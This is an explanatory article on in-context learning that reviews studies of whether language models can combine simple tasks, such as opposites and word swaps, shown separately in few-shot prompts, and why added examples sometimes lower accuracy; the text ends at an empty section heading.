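# Why language models fail to use the compositional structure of few-shot prompts

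## What does a prompt made of simple and composite tasks contain?

In-context learning is when a language model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, someone who wants to translate Chinese words into English can write a few Chinese words next to their translations, add one more Chinese word, and have the model continue the text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such examples as "a pattern that maps some inputs to the corresponding outputs". The practice spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). That paper compared prompts with no examples, one example, and as many as fit into the model's context, typically 10 to 100. A prompt with several examples is called a few-shot prompt.

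The task in such a prompt can be simple, meaning a single operation such as replacing words with their opposites, or composite, meaning a combination of two or more simple tasks. Eight simple tasks already make 64 ordered pairs and 512 ordered triples, so no model can have practised every combination in training. It therefore matters whether a model can combine simple tasks from its prompt without having practised that combination. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on twelve openly available models in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, using tasks from a suite that Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) built for *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*

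### Opposites and a swap

One of the composite tasks uses two symbols, or operators, to mark what to do with a pair of words. An asterisk before the pair means "replace each word with its opposite", so `* Dry Lie` becomes `Wet Stand`. A hash sign after the pair means "swap the words", so `Sad Less #` becomes `Less Sad`. An input with both operators requires both operations, so `* Rich Humble #` becomes `Poor Proud` and then, after the swap, `Proud Poor`.

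Each example in the prompt is an input line followed by an output line. The prompt ends with the query, which is an input with no output, and the text the model produces next is its answer.

The first word of the answer to this query distinguishes the likely mistakes, so wrong answers are worth reading as well as counting. A model that performs both operations begins with `Proud`. If it only gives opposites, it begins with `Poor`; if it only swaps, it begins with `Humble`; and if it copies the input, it begins with `Rich`.

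The usual scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only if an answer is identical to the expected one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of how abilities emerge during training, applies this rule to all 91 of its tasks. Xu and colleagues also call their score exact match, but they divide the number of matching words by the length of the correct answer, which is more lenient. Under their rule, `Proud Rich` can earn half a point, and `Poor Proud` earns credit only if the comparison ignores word order.

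Exact-match scoring can also reject reasonable opposites. In one of the examples, the expected opposite of "eager" is "listless", and a model that answers "reluctant" gets no credit. This probably partly explains why the nine Llama and Mistral models that Xu and colleagues tested on this pair of tasks scored only 51 to 68% on opposites alone, but 100% on swaps alone. Low accuracy on the combined task is therefore not entirely due to a failure to combine the two.

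### Why the operators are arbitrary

Xu and colleagues chose an invented notation, in which `*` means "replace these words with their opposites", so that the model has to get the meaning from the prompt. A model of this kind can already answer a plain question about the opposite of "dry", so a test made of such questions would measure what it retained from training. The asterisk has other uses in ordinary text, such as multiplication and footnotes, but not this one. They concede that nobody can guarantee that a model's training data contained nothing similar.

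The prompt therefore only has to link a symbol to an operation that the model can already perform. For these tasks, "identifying" a skill seems more accurate than "learning" one, though Liu and colleagues write of models learning novel skills during inference. This makes the test easier than it sounds, and a failure harder to attribute to missing knowledge.

In the earlier study, Xu and colleagues explained the operators in a sentence before the examples, so their models could learn what each symbol meant from either the sentence or the examples. They report that such instructions were of limited benefit to the open models. The sample prompts that Liu and colleagues print contain no such sentence.

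### Three kinds of prompt

Experiments on this question use three kinds of prompt, which differ in the examples that come before the query. With `* Rich Humble #` as the query and `Proud Poor` as the right answer in each case, they look like this:

| Prompt | Examples before the query | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-task examples only | `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand`; `Sad Less #` → `Less Sad` | That the two operators can apply together, and how |
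| Composite examples only | `* Eager Proud #` → `Humble Listless` | What the two operators do jointly |
| Both | All of the above, in random order | Which examples bear on which part of the query |

A prompt with only simple-task examples is the purest test of whether a model can combine two operations, since the model never sees them combined. Composite examples alone hardly test this, because the model could learn "give the opposites in reverse order" as a single operation. Xu and colleagues make the same point, and use the composite-only prompt as a benchmark for how well a model can do the composite task when it is shown how. Each of their prompts contained ten examples.

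Liu and colleagues introduced the mixed prompt. Of the three prompts, it is the closest to what a helpful teacher would write, because it shows each skill on its own and also gives a few examples of the skills used together. It contains $k_1$ examples of one simple task, $k_2$ of the other, and $k_c$ composite examples. In most of their experiments, the two simple tasks have the same number of examples, $k$, so the prompt contains $2k + k_c$ examples in all. With $k = 10$ and $k_c = 5$, it contains 25 examples, only five of which show the two operations combined.

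The order of these examples is random. Liu and colleagues also tried grouping them by task. For the two models they checked, accuracy on opposition-and-swap differed drastically depending on whether the composite examples came first, in the middle or last. They therefore shuffled each prompt in four ways and averaged the results. Shuffling keeps the order from deciding the result, but it also means that only the operators and the words themselves indicate which task an example belongs to.

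### Composition by parts and by steps

Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine simple tasks. In composition by parts, each task applies to a different piece of the input, and in composition by steps, one task applies to the output of another.

In the example of composition by parts, `684 cat` becomes `685 CAT`. One task adds one to a number and the other capitalises a word. If $f$ and $g$ are the two operations and $x$ and $y$ are the two pieces of the input, the answer is $f(x), g(y)$, so neither operation acts on the other's result. The example uses no operators because the number and the word are easy to tell apart.

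Opposition-and-swap is a composition by steps. If $f$ takes opposites and $g$ swaps, the answer is $g(f(x))$. The intermediate result, `Poor Proud`, appears in neither the query nor the answer. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* also chains simple tasks, using 53 of them, such as capitalising a word or naming a country's capital, to build 38 composites. Chaining by rule lets the experimenter know exactly which simple tasks each composite depends on.

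The order of operations matters only for some tasks, although "by steps" suggests a fixed order. Swapping the words first gives `Humble Rich` and then the same final answer, `Proud Poor`, so a correct answer doesn't show which operation came first. Order does change the answer in one arithmetic task from the earlier suite, where `#` means "add the two numbers and one more" and `@` means "take the remainder after division". For the query `8 # 9 @ 7`, adding first gives 18, which leaves 4 when divided by 7. Taking the remainder first gives 2, and 8 + 2 + 1 is 11. Xu and colleagues accepted both answers.

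The nine composite tasks that Liu and colleagues tested include both kinds of composition, so an average accuracy over all nine combines results from the two kinds.

### How a transformer processes the prompt

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Current models have from 12 to more than 100 layers (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

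In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes how much weight to give to the tokens before it and mixes in information from them accordingly. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each head as specialised in one type of retrieval. Papers on attention call one of the vectors in this computation a "query", which is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt. After attention, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each token separately.

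Neither component replaces what was there before. Each adds its result to a running total, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave that total its usual name in work on transformers, the residual stream. At any layer it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which leaves out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

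$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its contribution. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Information flows only from left to right, so the internal state at `* Dry Lie` cannot depend on a query that comes later. Any sorting of the examples that the query requires must happen at the query or after it. When the prompt asks for the answer alone, the model also cannot write out intermediate steps. The first word of the right answer, `Proud`, is the opposite of the second word of the input, so both operations must have taken effect before the model writes anything. If the model computes `Poor Proud` as an intermediate result, it would have to be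 in the residual stream.

### What using the structure would require

To get `Proud Poor` from the simple-task examples in a mixed prompt, a model would have to recognise that the query is composite. `* Rich Humble #` looks a lot like an opposition input with an extra symbol at the end, or a swap input with an extra symbol at the front, and the prompt contains many examples of each.

The model would also have to learn what `*` means from inputs like `* Dry Lie` and what `#` means from inputs like `Sad Less #`. The composite examples carry information about both operators, but each output combines the effects of the two.

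The model must then apply each skill at the right step. Once it has replaced the words in the query with their opposites, it has `Poor Proud #`, an ordinary swap input like those in the prompt's examples. Each simple-task example is, in effect, a worked example of one step of the composite task. A model that has both skills can still fail if it loses track of the steps. For instance, if it applies opposition twice, it turns `Rich Humble` into `Poor Proud` and then back into `Rich Humble`.

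Simple-task examples would be useful evidence for a model that met these requirements. If each operator could stand for any of the eight operations in the suite's simple tasks, there would be 64 possible pairings. An example that settles the meaning of `*` cuts these to eight, and one that settles `#` leaves a single pairing. The composite examples then need only show that the operations combine. Further examples may be redundant, but they cannot bring back a possibility that earlier ones excluded. Real models are not ideal reasoners of this kind, but the idealisation shows which way accuracy should move.

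Xu and colleagues built a similar idea into their definition of compositional ability, for prompts with simple-task examples only. A model has the ability on a given composite task if examples of both simple tasks together yield accuracy at least as high as examples of either one alone. The equivalent for mixed prompts is that, with the number of composite examples fixed, adding simple-task examples should raise accuracy or leave it where it is:

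$$\text{Acc}(k+1, k_c) \geq \text{Acc}(k, k_c)$$

A flat line would not be a serious failure, because the composite examples may already have taught the model all it needs. A falling line would mean that the extra examples hurt performance. Some of that harm could come from the prompt's length alone, since Barolo notes that models tend to give less attention to material in the middle of a prompt. But adding composite examples also lengthens the prompt, so comparing the effects of adding simple and composite examples partly tests whether length is the cause.

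Earlier work also gave some practical reason to expect simple-task examples to help. In *Skills-in-Context*, Chen, Pan and colleagues found it crucial to put basic skills and composite examples in the same prompt. But their composite examples were explicitly linked to the skills, whereas a shuffled list of inputs and outputs leaves the model to make that connection. Liu and colleagues found that adding simple-task examples to such lists usually lowered accuracy.

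## Can models combine tasks when shown only the simple ones?

Liu and colleagues took their tasks from a study by Xu and colleagues, who asked the more basic question of whether a model can combine two simple tasks when the prompt shows each one only on its own. Xu and colleagues opened with an example that both GPT-4 and Claude 3 failed. An asterisk meant "write this word in capitals", and parentheses meant "swap these two words". GPT-4 followed examples of either task correctly, but for the query `( * pie * sports )` it answered `sports * pie *` instead of `SPORTS PIE`, swapping the words without capitalising them.

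A single prompt is weak evidence, so most of the study consists of larger tests on open models. Nearly all of those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current systems perform. But later experiments reuse the same tasks and therefore have the same weaknesses.

### Results for seven pairs of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested each pair of tasks in four settings. The first two tested the simple tasks separately. In the third, the examples showed only the simple tasks, but the query was composite. In the fourth, which served as the benchmark, the examples were composite too. The main results cover nine models: Llama with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B and 8x7B. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the nine, in percent.

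| Pair of tasks | Combined by | First task alone | Second task alone | Composite query, simple-task examples | Composite query, composite examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals + add one | parts | 77–99 | 99–100 | 57–99 | 98–100 |
| Past tense + add one | parts | 98–100 | 99–100 | 14–80 | 95–100 |
| Capitals + swap | steps | 98–100 | 100 | 0–42 | 66–100 |
| Past tense + swap | steps | 97–100 | 100 | 0–62 | 86–98 |
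| Capitals + sum of two number words | steps | 95–100 | 56–100 | 2–44 | 9–100 |
| Opposites + swap | steps | 51–68 | 100 | 0 | 0–37 |
| Remainder + sum plus one | steps | 5–43 | 3–90 | 0–5 | 4–13 |

Capitals and swap is the most informative row. All nine models scored at least 98% on each task alone. When the prompt contained only simple-task examples, their scores on composite queries ranged from 0% (Llama 7B) to 42% (Mistral 8x7B). With composite examples, eight models scored 95% or more, and Llama 7B scored 66%. Weakness on the individual tasks can't explain why those eight models usually needed composite examples to combine them.

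The instruction that Xu and colleagues print for this task assigns the asterisk to swapping and a hash sign to capitals, which contradicts their examples. This may be a slip, or the instruction may belong to another version of the task. If the real prompts contained it, some of the failure would come from a misleading instruction. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because scores in the other settings were high.

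Bigger models did not reliably do better. On capitals and swap, Llama 13B scored 30% and Llama 65B scored 13%. On past tense and swap, the smallest Llama scored 57% and the largest 5%, while Llama 2 rose from 0% at 7B to 62% at 70B. Xu and colleagues speculate that some unknown bias from pretraining affected Llama 65B. An earlier abstract of the work, *Dichotomy in Compositional Reasoning*, divided composite tasks into ones where size helps and ones where models fail and size typically doesn't help. The results don't fit those two groups neatly, and the final paper uses the term "variability" instead.

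Its appendix adds a few results for Llama 3. On capitals and swap, the 8B model scored 52% and the 70B model 72%, compared with 7% and 37% for the Llama 2 models of similar size. The newer generation had closed a good part of the gap by 2024.

### Failures that come from weak parts

Low composite scores on the pair that includes the remainder task are poor evidence that models fail to compose, though Xu and colleagues cite the pair as such a case. The remainder task uses numbers up to 1,000, and no model got more than 43% of remainders right even when that was the only task. Composite examples raised accuracy on the combined task to 13% at best, so a score of 0 to 5% from simple-task examples is unsurprising. Llama 2 70B is a partial exception, since it scored 43% and 90% on the two simple tasks and might have managed more than 1% on the composite. But it reached only 12% with composite examples,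 so most of its errors seem to come from the arithmetic.

The combination of opposites and swap is harder to judge. All nine models score zero on it, but they are also weak on one of its components, and a correct answer needs two opposites. How much this limits the score we should expect depends on whether the simple test asked for one word or two. The published examples differ on this. Xu and colleagues list a single word, `Above` → `Below`, while Liu and colleagues print a pair, `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand`, and give the composite's name in the code as "oppopair swap".

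Because the scoring rule gives credit for each matching word, the answer matters less than it might. With one word or two, 51 to 68% is the share of words that a model got right. Call that share $p$. If success on one word is independent of success on the other, the model gets both right $p^2$ of the time:

$$0.51^2 \approx 0.26 \qquad 0.68^2 \approx 0.46$$

Weakness at producing opposites should therefore limit fully correct answers to roughly 26 to 46%, and the average score, which includes partial credit, to 51 to 68%. If the simple test instead used pairs and required both words to be correct, the limit for fully correct answers would also be 51 to 68%. Zero is far below all of these limits.

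Scores with composite examples help to show which models failed to combine the tasks. With these examples, the two Mistral models scored 35% and 32%, and Llama 2 13B and 70B both scored 37%. Those scores are more than half of the generous ceiling set by each model's score on opposites, and about four fifths or more of the strict one. These four models could evidently do the combined task to a fair extent, yet they scored zero when shown only simple-task examples. Llama 7B scored zero even with composite examples, and the other four models scored 7 to 12%, so the zeros these five scored with simple-task examples are much weaker evidence of a failure to combine the tasks.

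A model can also score zero after doing one of the two tasks correctly. For `* Rich Humble #`, neither `Poor Proud` (opposites only) nor `Humble Rich` (swap only) has a correct word in the correct place, so nine models that always did only one of the tasks would all score zero too.

### Partial credit favours composition by parts

The models did much better at composition by parts. Given examples such as `435` → `436` and `cow` → `COW`, they scored 57 to 99% on queries like `684 cat`. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can combine tasks whose inputs separate into distinct segments, and that larger models do this better.

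Their scoring rule inflates the contrast, however. A model that adds one to the number and leaves the word alone writes `685 cat`, which matches one word of two and earns 50%. Doing half the job on a composition by steps usually earns nothing. To see what the scores guarantee, let $s$ be a model's average score and $q$ the share of its answers that are fully right. The remaining answers earn at most half a point each, so

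$$s \leq q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \geq 2s - 1.$$

Llama 65B scored 99%, so at least 98% of its answers were fully right. Llama 7B scored 57%, which guarantees only that at least 14% were. Both Mistral models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 65B scored above 90%, so most of their answers must have been fully right. The middling models may owe much of their scores to half-finished answers.

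Past tense with add one is also a composition by parts, but it doesn't fit the pattern well. Scores ranged from 14% (Llama 30B) to 80% (two of the Llama 2 models), although every model was nearly perfect on both components. Four models scored between 32% and 46%, which is less than they would have got by always doing just one of the two tasks. Llama 7B scored 40%, lower than its 57% on past tense with swap, which is a composition by steps.

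Another problem with the comparison is that it changes two things at once, either of which could make the task harder. The easy pairs need no operators, so `684 cat` is two familiar inputs side by side. In `( * bell * ford )`, the operations share an input, and the model also has to decode two invented symbols.

Still, some version of the divide persists in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026). A 7B model given written procedures and worked examples handled 16 of 18 pairs of edits to different fields of a record about as well in one call as in two, but the edits in all six order-dependent pairs still interfered with each other.

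### A theory of the easy case

Xu and colleagues back their results with a mathematical model, a linear self-attention network. It has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP, and none of the non-linear steps of a real transformer. Each input, $x$, is a list of numbers that describe its features. Each label, $y$, has one entry per task, and the entry's sign gives a yes-or-no answer. An example of a simple task fills in only that task's entry, while a composite query requires all of them.

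After training, and with small correction terms left out, the network's prediction for a query $x_q$ reduces to

$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,\left(x_i^\top \Gamma^{-1} x_q\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\Gamma$ is a fixed matrix that depends on how the features vary. The term in brackets measures how much example $i$ resembles the query. The prediction is thus a weighted vote, in which each example contributes its label in proportion to its resemblance to the query.

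The theory needs two conditions. The tasks must have disjoint feature subspaces, meaning that the features which decide one task's label play no part in the other's. They must also have confined support: an example of one task has values close to zero on all features that belong to the other task. (A further assumption keeps the correlation between the two groups of features small.)

Their toy case makes this concrete. An object is red or blue, and a circle or a square, so its features are (red, blue, circle, square). One simple task asks for the colour and the other for the shape. The prompt contains two examples:

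- a red thing with no shape, $(1,0,0,0)$, with the label $(1,0)$
- a circle with no colour, $(0,0,1,0)$, with the label $(0,1)$

The query is a red circle, $(1,0,1,0)$, which overlaps with both examples. The first example contributes $(1,0)$ and the second contributes $(0,1)$, so the sum points in the direction $(1,1)$, which means "red and a circle". The contributions don't interfere because each example is blank where the other is informative. With colour examples alone, the network would get the colour but give no answer on shape.

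Theorem 1 generalises this. If $S_k$ and $S_g$ are the examples of two tasks that meet the conditions, then with high probability

$$\text{Acc}(S_k) + \text{Acc}(S_g) \leq \text{Acc}(S_k \cup S_g)$$

where accuracy is the share of label entries with the right sign. In the toy case, either set of examples alone yields a half, and the two together yield 1.

Corollary 1 is meant to cover the failures. It establishes that without confined support there is at least one setting in which

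$$\text{Acc}(S_k) = \text{Acc}(S_g) = \text{Acc}(S_k \cup S_g)$$

so examples of both tasks are no better than examples of one. But this clashes with the paper's own definition. In words, Definition 1 attributes compositional ability to a model with "higher accuracy" from both sets of examples than from either one. Its formula uses $\leq$, and so permits equality. By the formula, the corollary's failure case counts as a success. A strict inequality would repair the definition.

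The proof has a deeper problem because its setting gives every simple-task example the correct labels for both tasks, although the set-up allowed a simple example to fill in only one. Examples of either task then teach the network everything it needs, so the second set adds nothing, and all three accuracies could be equal and high. This hardly resembles the results for Llama 65B, which scored 100% on capitals and on swaps but 13% on the two combined.

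Theorem 2 represents model size by the rank of the network's weight matrices (roughly, how many independent directions they can use). As the rank falls, so does the upper bound on expected accuracy. This is weak support for claims about actual accuracy, since a large model can perform well below its bound, as Llama 65B did.

The theory does not include composition by steps, $g(f(x))$, in which one task takes another task's output as its input. Both label entries come straight from the same input, so "red and a circle" has the form $f(x), g(y)$. The network also has no word order, operators, second layer that could work on the result of the first, or knowledge from pretraining on text. The theory gives a plausible reason why separate parts are easy, but it leaves the failures on swaps and opposites largely unexplained.

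### Which examples help

Composite examples help far more than simple-task ones, which raises the question of what makes an example useful. *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had studied this a year earlier. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar components. In the paper's test suite, CoFe, a model must translate English sentences into a formal notation, so that "A visitor in the pile rolled a resident" becomes `ROLL ( IN ( VISITOR , PILE ) , RESIDENT , NONE )`. The examples in the prompt contain every word of the test sentence but never the combination under test. Here, they might attach phrases like "in a room" only to the object of a sentence, while the test sentence attaches "in the pile" to the subject.

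CoFe has 4,785 test cases, each with ten examples, in five categories. An and colleagues ran it on six models of the GPT series, varying only the choice of examples. When they picked examples that covered the right words, the best model, code-davinci-002, averaged 60.9%. When they also favoured examples with a sentence structure similar to the test case's, it averaged 75.6%. The original davinci model's average rose from 26.7% to 44.0%.

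The gains were uneven. Code-davinci-002 scored 99.8% on putting a known word into a new grammatical role, but scores on deeply nested phrases rose only from 12.3% to 26.0%. For phrases in a new position, as in the sentence about the visitor, similarity helped little. Choosing examples that were individually simple and different from one another helped more, and simple examples led to scores around 10 points higher than complex ones did.

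The order of the examples hardly mattered, changing results by at most 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that order had a large effect for opposites and swap. One likely reason is that all the examples in a CoFe prompt demonstrate the same translation task, so none of them suggests a different operation.

These results suggest that the models tested on capitals and swap may mostly have needed to see the structure of the composite task. `* apple` and `( farm frog )` together introduce all the symbols in `( * bell * ford )`, but only composite examples also show its structure. Part of the benefit in CoFe may therefore be less impressive than it sounds, because a structurally similar example leaves less for the model to recombine. An and colleagues make much the same point when they explain why similarity should help. They also ran each test only once, because of the cost, and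 their models are even older than Llama 2.

Xu and colleagues drew on CoFe and its parent dataset, COGS, to create two composite translation tasks. In one, the model has to turn passive examples into an active sentence and also move a noun from object to subject. Models did fairly well on both tasks, and larger models made fewer errors, particularly among the Llama 2 models. Xu and colleagues consider the tasks separable because the two changes affect different parts of the sentence. They also suspect that the models handle natural language better than special symbols.

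CoFe offers some support for that suspicion. In the standard version, each word in the output is just the capitalised English word, so "cat" becomes `CAT`. When An and colleagues replaced these with random letters, so that "cat" became `MXR`, accuracy dropped sharply, and the models also made more mistakes in the brackets and commas, which had not changed. An arbitrary code therefore makes combining harder even when the prompt defines it. But this can't fully explain the results for capitals and swap, because most models scored above 95% there with composite examples, in which the operators were just as arbitrary.

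## What happens when simple-task examples are added to composite ones?

Liu and colleagues gave their twelve models mixed prompts and varied how many examples of each kind came before a composite query. They used nine values from 2 to 30 for $k$, the number of examples from each simple task, and 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 for $k_c$, the number of composite examples. The prompts therefore contained between 4 and 70 examples.

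Extra composite examples raised accuracy, but extra simple-task examples usually lowered it. Llama 13B's accuracy, for instance, fell by 7.5 points on average as $k$ went from 2 to 30.

The 7.5-point fall is an average over all nine composite tasks and all five values of $k_c$. Six of the tasks had 100 queries each and the other three had 78 or 84, for a total of 846. Each setting was run with four random seeds. Even if the repeats added no information, the standard error of an average over 846 queries would be at most 1.7 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

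The average probably understates the fall in accuracy on some tasks. Five of the nine tasks involve capitals, which most of these models handle almost perfectly. In other settings accuracy could not fall. For instance, all nine models that Xu and colleagues tested scored zero on opposites and swap without composite examples.

However, even when simple-task examples outnumbered composite ones by 60 to 2 ($k = 30$, $k_c = 2$), average accuracy still ranged from 33% (Llama 7B) to 81% (Llama 2 70B). Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, scored 77%.

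### Where the extra examples did little harm

The smaller DeepSeek model, with 8 billion parameters, seemed to be harmed less than the others. Liu and colleagues found that once the prompt contained enough composite examples, its accuracy levelled off on some of the easier tasks but could still fall on some other tasks. Llama 2 70B and Mistral 8x7B behaved similarly. Their scores were high and steady on many tasks when $k_c$ was large, but again fell substantially on opposites and swap.

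The steady scores are informative even near the accuracy ceiling, because more simple-task examples could still make a model worse, though they have little room to improve it. If its accuracy holds steady, the model has coped with up to 60 examples of the wrong task. Accuracy is a coarse measure of this, since the right answer can become less probable and still be the most probable one. Even so, the harm seems to depend on how well the composite examples have already established the task.

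### The same harm in reverse

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding composite examples to prompts with simple queries such as `* Dry Lie`. This lowered accuracy, which they take as further evidence that the models don't distinguish between simple and composite examples.

A simple query requires no combining. The model only has to follow the prompt's examples of the same task, which have the same single operator in the same place. If the composite examples still make its answers worse, that is good evidence that the model confuses the tasks. It also makes composition seem less central, because part of the problem must then be that one task in a prompt can interfere with another, whether or not either is composite.

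### What else changes as the prompt grows

Adding simple-task examples also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to their content, such as the order of the examples. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were very sensitive to this order. Shuffling the examples doesn't keep the composite ones at a constant distance from the query.

In a random order, the $2k$ simple-task examples spread evenly, on average, over the $k_c + 1$ gaps before, between and after the composite ones. The expected number that come after the last composite example is therefore

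$$\frac{2k}{k_c + 1}$$

With five composite examples, the prompt changes as follows:

| $k$ | Examples in the prompt | Share that are composite | Simple-task examples after the last composite one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 56% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 25 | 20% | 3.3 |
| 30 | 65 | 8% | 10 |

A larger $k$ makes the prompt longer, reduces the share of composite examples in it, and moves them further from the query. Each change could lower accuracy even in a model that has no particular trouble with composition.

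The gains from composite examples don't rule this out. Going from $k_c = 0$ to $k_c = 10$ adds only ten examples, while going from $k = 2$ to $k = 30$ adds 56. The added length might hurt performance a little over the first range and a lot over the second.

### Losses from worked solutions

Four recent studies found that examples can hurt even when a task requires no composition, which helps to show which of these explanations are plausible. Length may cause the largest losses in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they searched a large collection for similar problems and added these to the prompt with full worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a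 stronger reasoning model.

Every model did worse on AIME and GPQA with worked examples than with none. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to models copying steps from problems that only look similar and failing to carry over the useful strategy. In one case, the worked example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each summed to about 18. The model applied the same step to a question about divisibility by 22, where it didn't work.

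Such cases show that copying happens, but not how much of the loss it causes. The length of the examples could also explain the loss. The worked solutions for AIME, including their final answers, averaged about 6,900 tokens, so three of them take up nearly 21,000 of the 32,000 tokens allowed. That leaves about 11,000 for the question and the model's own working, which is less than the longest worked solution, at almost 14,000. The solutions for GPQA were less than half as long on average, and the losses on that benchmark were smaller.

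The attempted remedies don't establish the cause either. When Wang and colleagues let a model reason with a worked example in the prompt but removed the example before the final answer, accuracy improved but remained lower than with no examples. Removing the example could have helped by reducing copying or by shortening the prompt.

A more elaborate procedure had the model compare the two problems and extract a strategy, then withheld the worked solution. This raised a 7B model's AIME 2025 score from 42% with no examples to 48%. Taking the most common of three independently sampled answers gave 46.7%, so extra computation may account for most of the gain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the remaining difference is less than half a problem.

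### Random text as a control for length

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tried to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the examples' content. He gave twelve open models two tasks in Ukrainian, classifying news texts by topic and court cases by outcome. Prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as prompts without them. As a control, he replaced the examples with random text of the same length.

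The control measures a change inside the model, however, and not a change in accuracy. If $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the internal state from which the model predicts its answer without examples, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the corresponding state with examples or random text, the measure is

$$\text{shift} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_0, \mathbf{h})$$

which is zero if the two states point in the same direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, examples produced a shift of 0.319 and random text produced 0.252, or 79% as much. Ovcharov concludes that most of the apparent effect of the examples on this model came from length.

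That doesn't hold for most of the other models. According to the abstract, length accounts for 40 to 79% of the shift, but only three of the twelve models in the results fall within that range. In the other nine, random text produced less than a third of the shift that examples did.

The evidence that examples reduced accuracy is also weak. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that lost accuracy on both tasks, by 2.5 points on news (five of 204 texts) and 1.0 on court cases (two of 196). Neither loss is statistically significant. When Ovcharov blocked the model's attention to the examples, it got seven more news texts right than when it could attend to them, and two more than when it had no examples. He calls this causal proof of harm, but the difference is small and comes from a single model, which he ran in a compressed form.

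Examples rarely hurt, which may be the more informative result for this question. Among the ten models with valid answers, nine improved on news and eight on court cases, and the average gain on news was 24 points. A longer prompt is therefore not harmful in itself when all its examples demonstrate the query's task. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an exception for the 12B version of Gemma 3, where no way of adding examples beat using a single one, and several did worse. But extra examples helped in most of that paper's settings.

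### Correct examples that mislead

Researchers can test how the content of examples affects a model, without making the prompt longer, by replacing some examples and keeping the total number fixed. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, using film reviews that a model had to label positive or negative. Each prompt contained 32 labelled reviews. They replaced some reviews with edited versions that reversed the sentiment, often by negation, and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" was labelled "negative". Every example was therefore still correct, and each came with an instruction stating the task.

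The control replaced reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary reviews for eight of the fifteen models.

| Model | Ordinary examples | All examples edited | All examples neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 57 | 86 |
| Llama 2 13B | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 66 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
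| Gemma 4 2B | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 92 | 100 |

Llama 2 7B scored much lower with correct but edited reviews as examples than with irrelevant facts, and lower than the 96% it scored with no examples. Most of the drop came when a large share of the reviews were edited, as the model still scored 95% with half of them edited and 80% with three quarters. Accuracy barely fell for large models, except Llama 2 70B.

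The effect also ran in the other direction. On edited reviews, Llama 2 7B scored 94% with no examples, but only 48% after 32 ordinary ones. With edited examples instead, it scored 89%. So ordinary examples of the right task can halve a model's accuracy if they look like the query but follow a different pattern. Resemblance can't fully explain the results, though, because two of the smallest models did even worse on edited reviews when the examples matched them. Gemma 4 2B fell from 46 to 29%, and Qwen 3.5 2B from 39 to 16%.

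Qiu and colleagues describe a prompt as a mixture of two kinds of evidence. If $w_i$ is the weight that example $i$ has in the model's answer, and the weights sum to one, the influence of the edited examples is

$$m = \sum_{i \in \text{edited}} w_i$$

This equals their share of the examples in the prompt only if all examples have the same weight. The formula is an idealisation, since nobody measured the weights, but it shows that counting the examples may not be enough.

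An example's position can change how much weight a model gives it, and the effect differs between models. With 28 of the 32 reviews edited, Llama 2 7B scored 73% when the edited reviews were at random positions but 58% when they came last. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better when the edited reviews came last, and worst when they came first. The growing distance between composite examples and the query could therefore explain some of the harm in one model and none in another.

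Results were similar for small models on harder tasks. When Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the examples of complex word problems, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 51% to 28%, while the accuracy of the 13B and 70B versions did not drop. On hard logic problems, distracting facts and reordered premises lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about six points.

### Interference between two tasks

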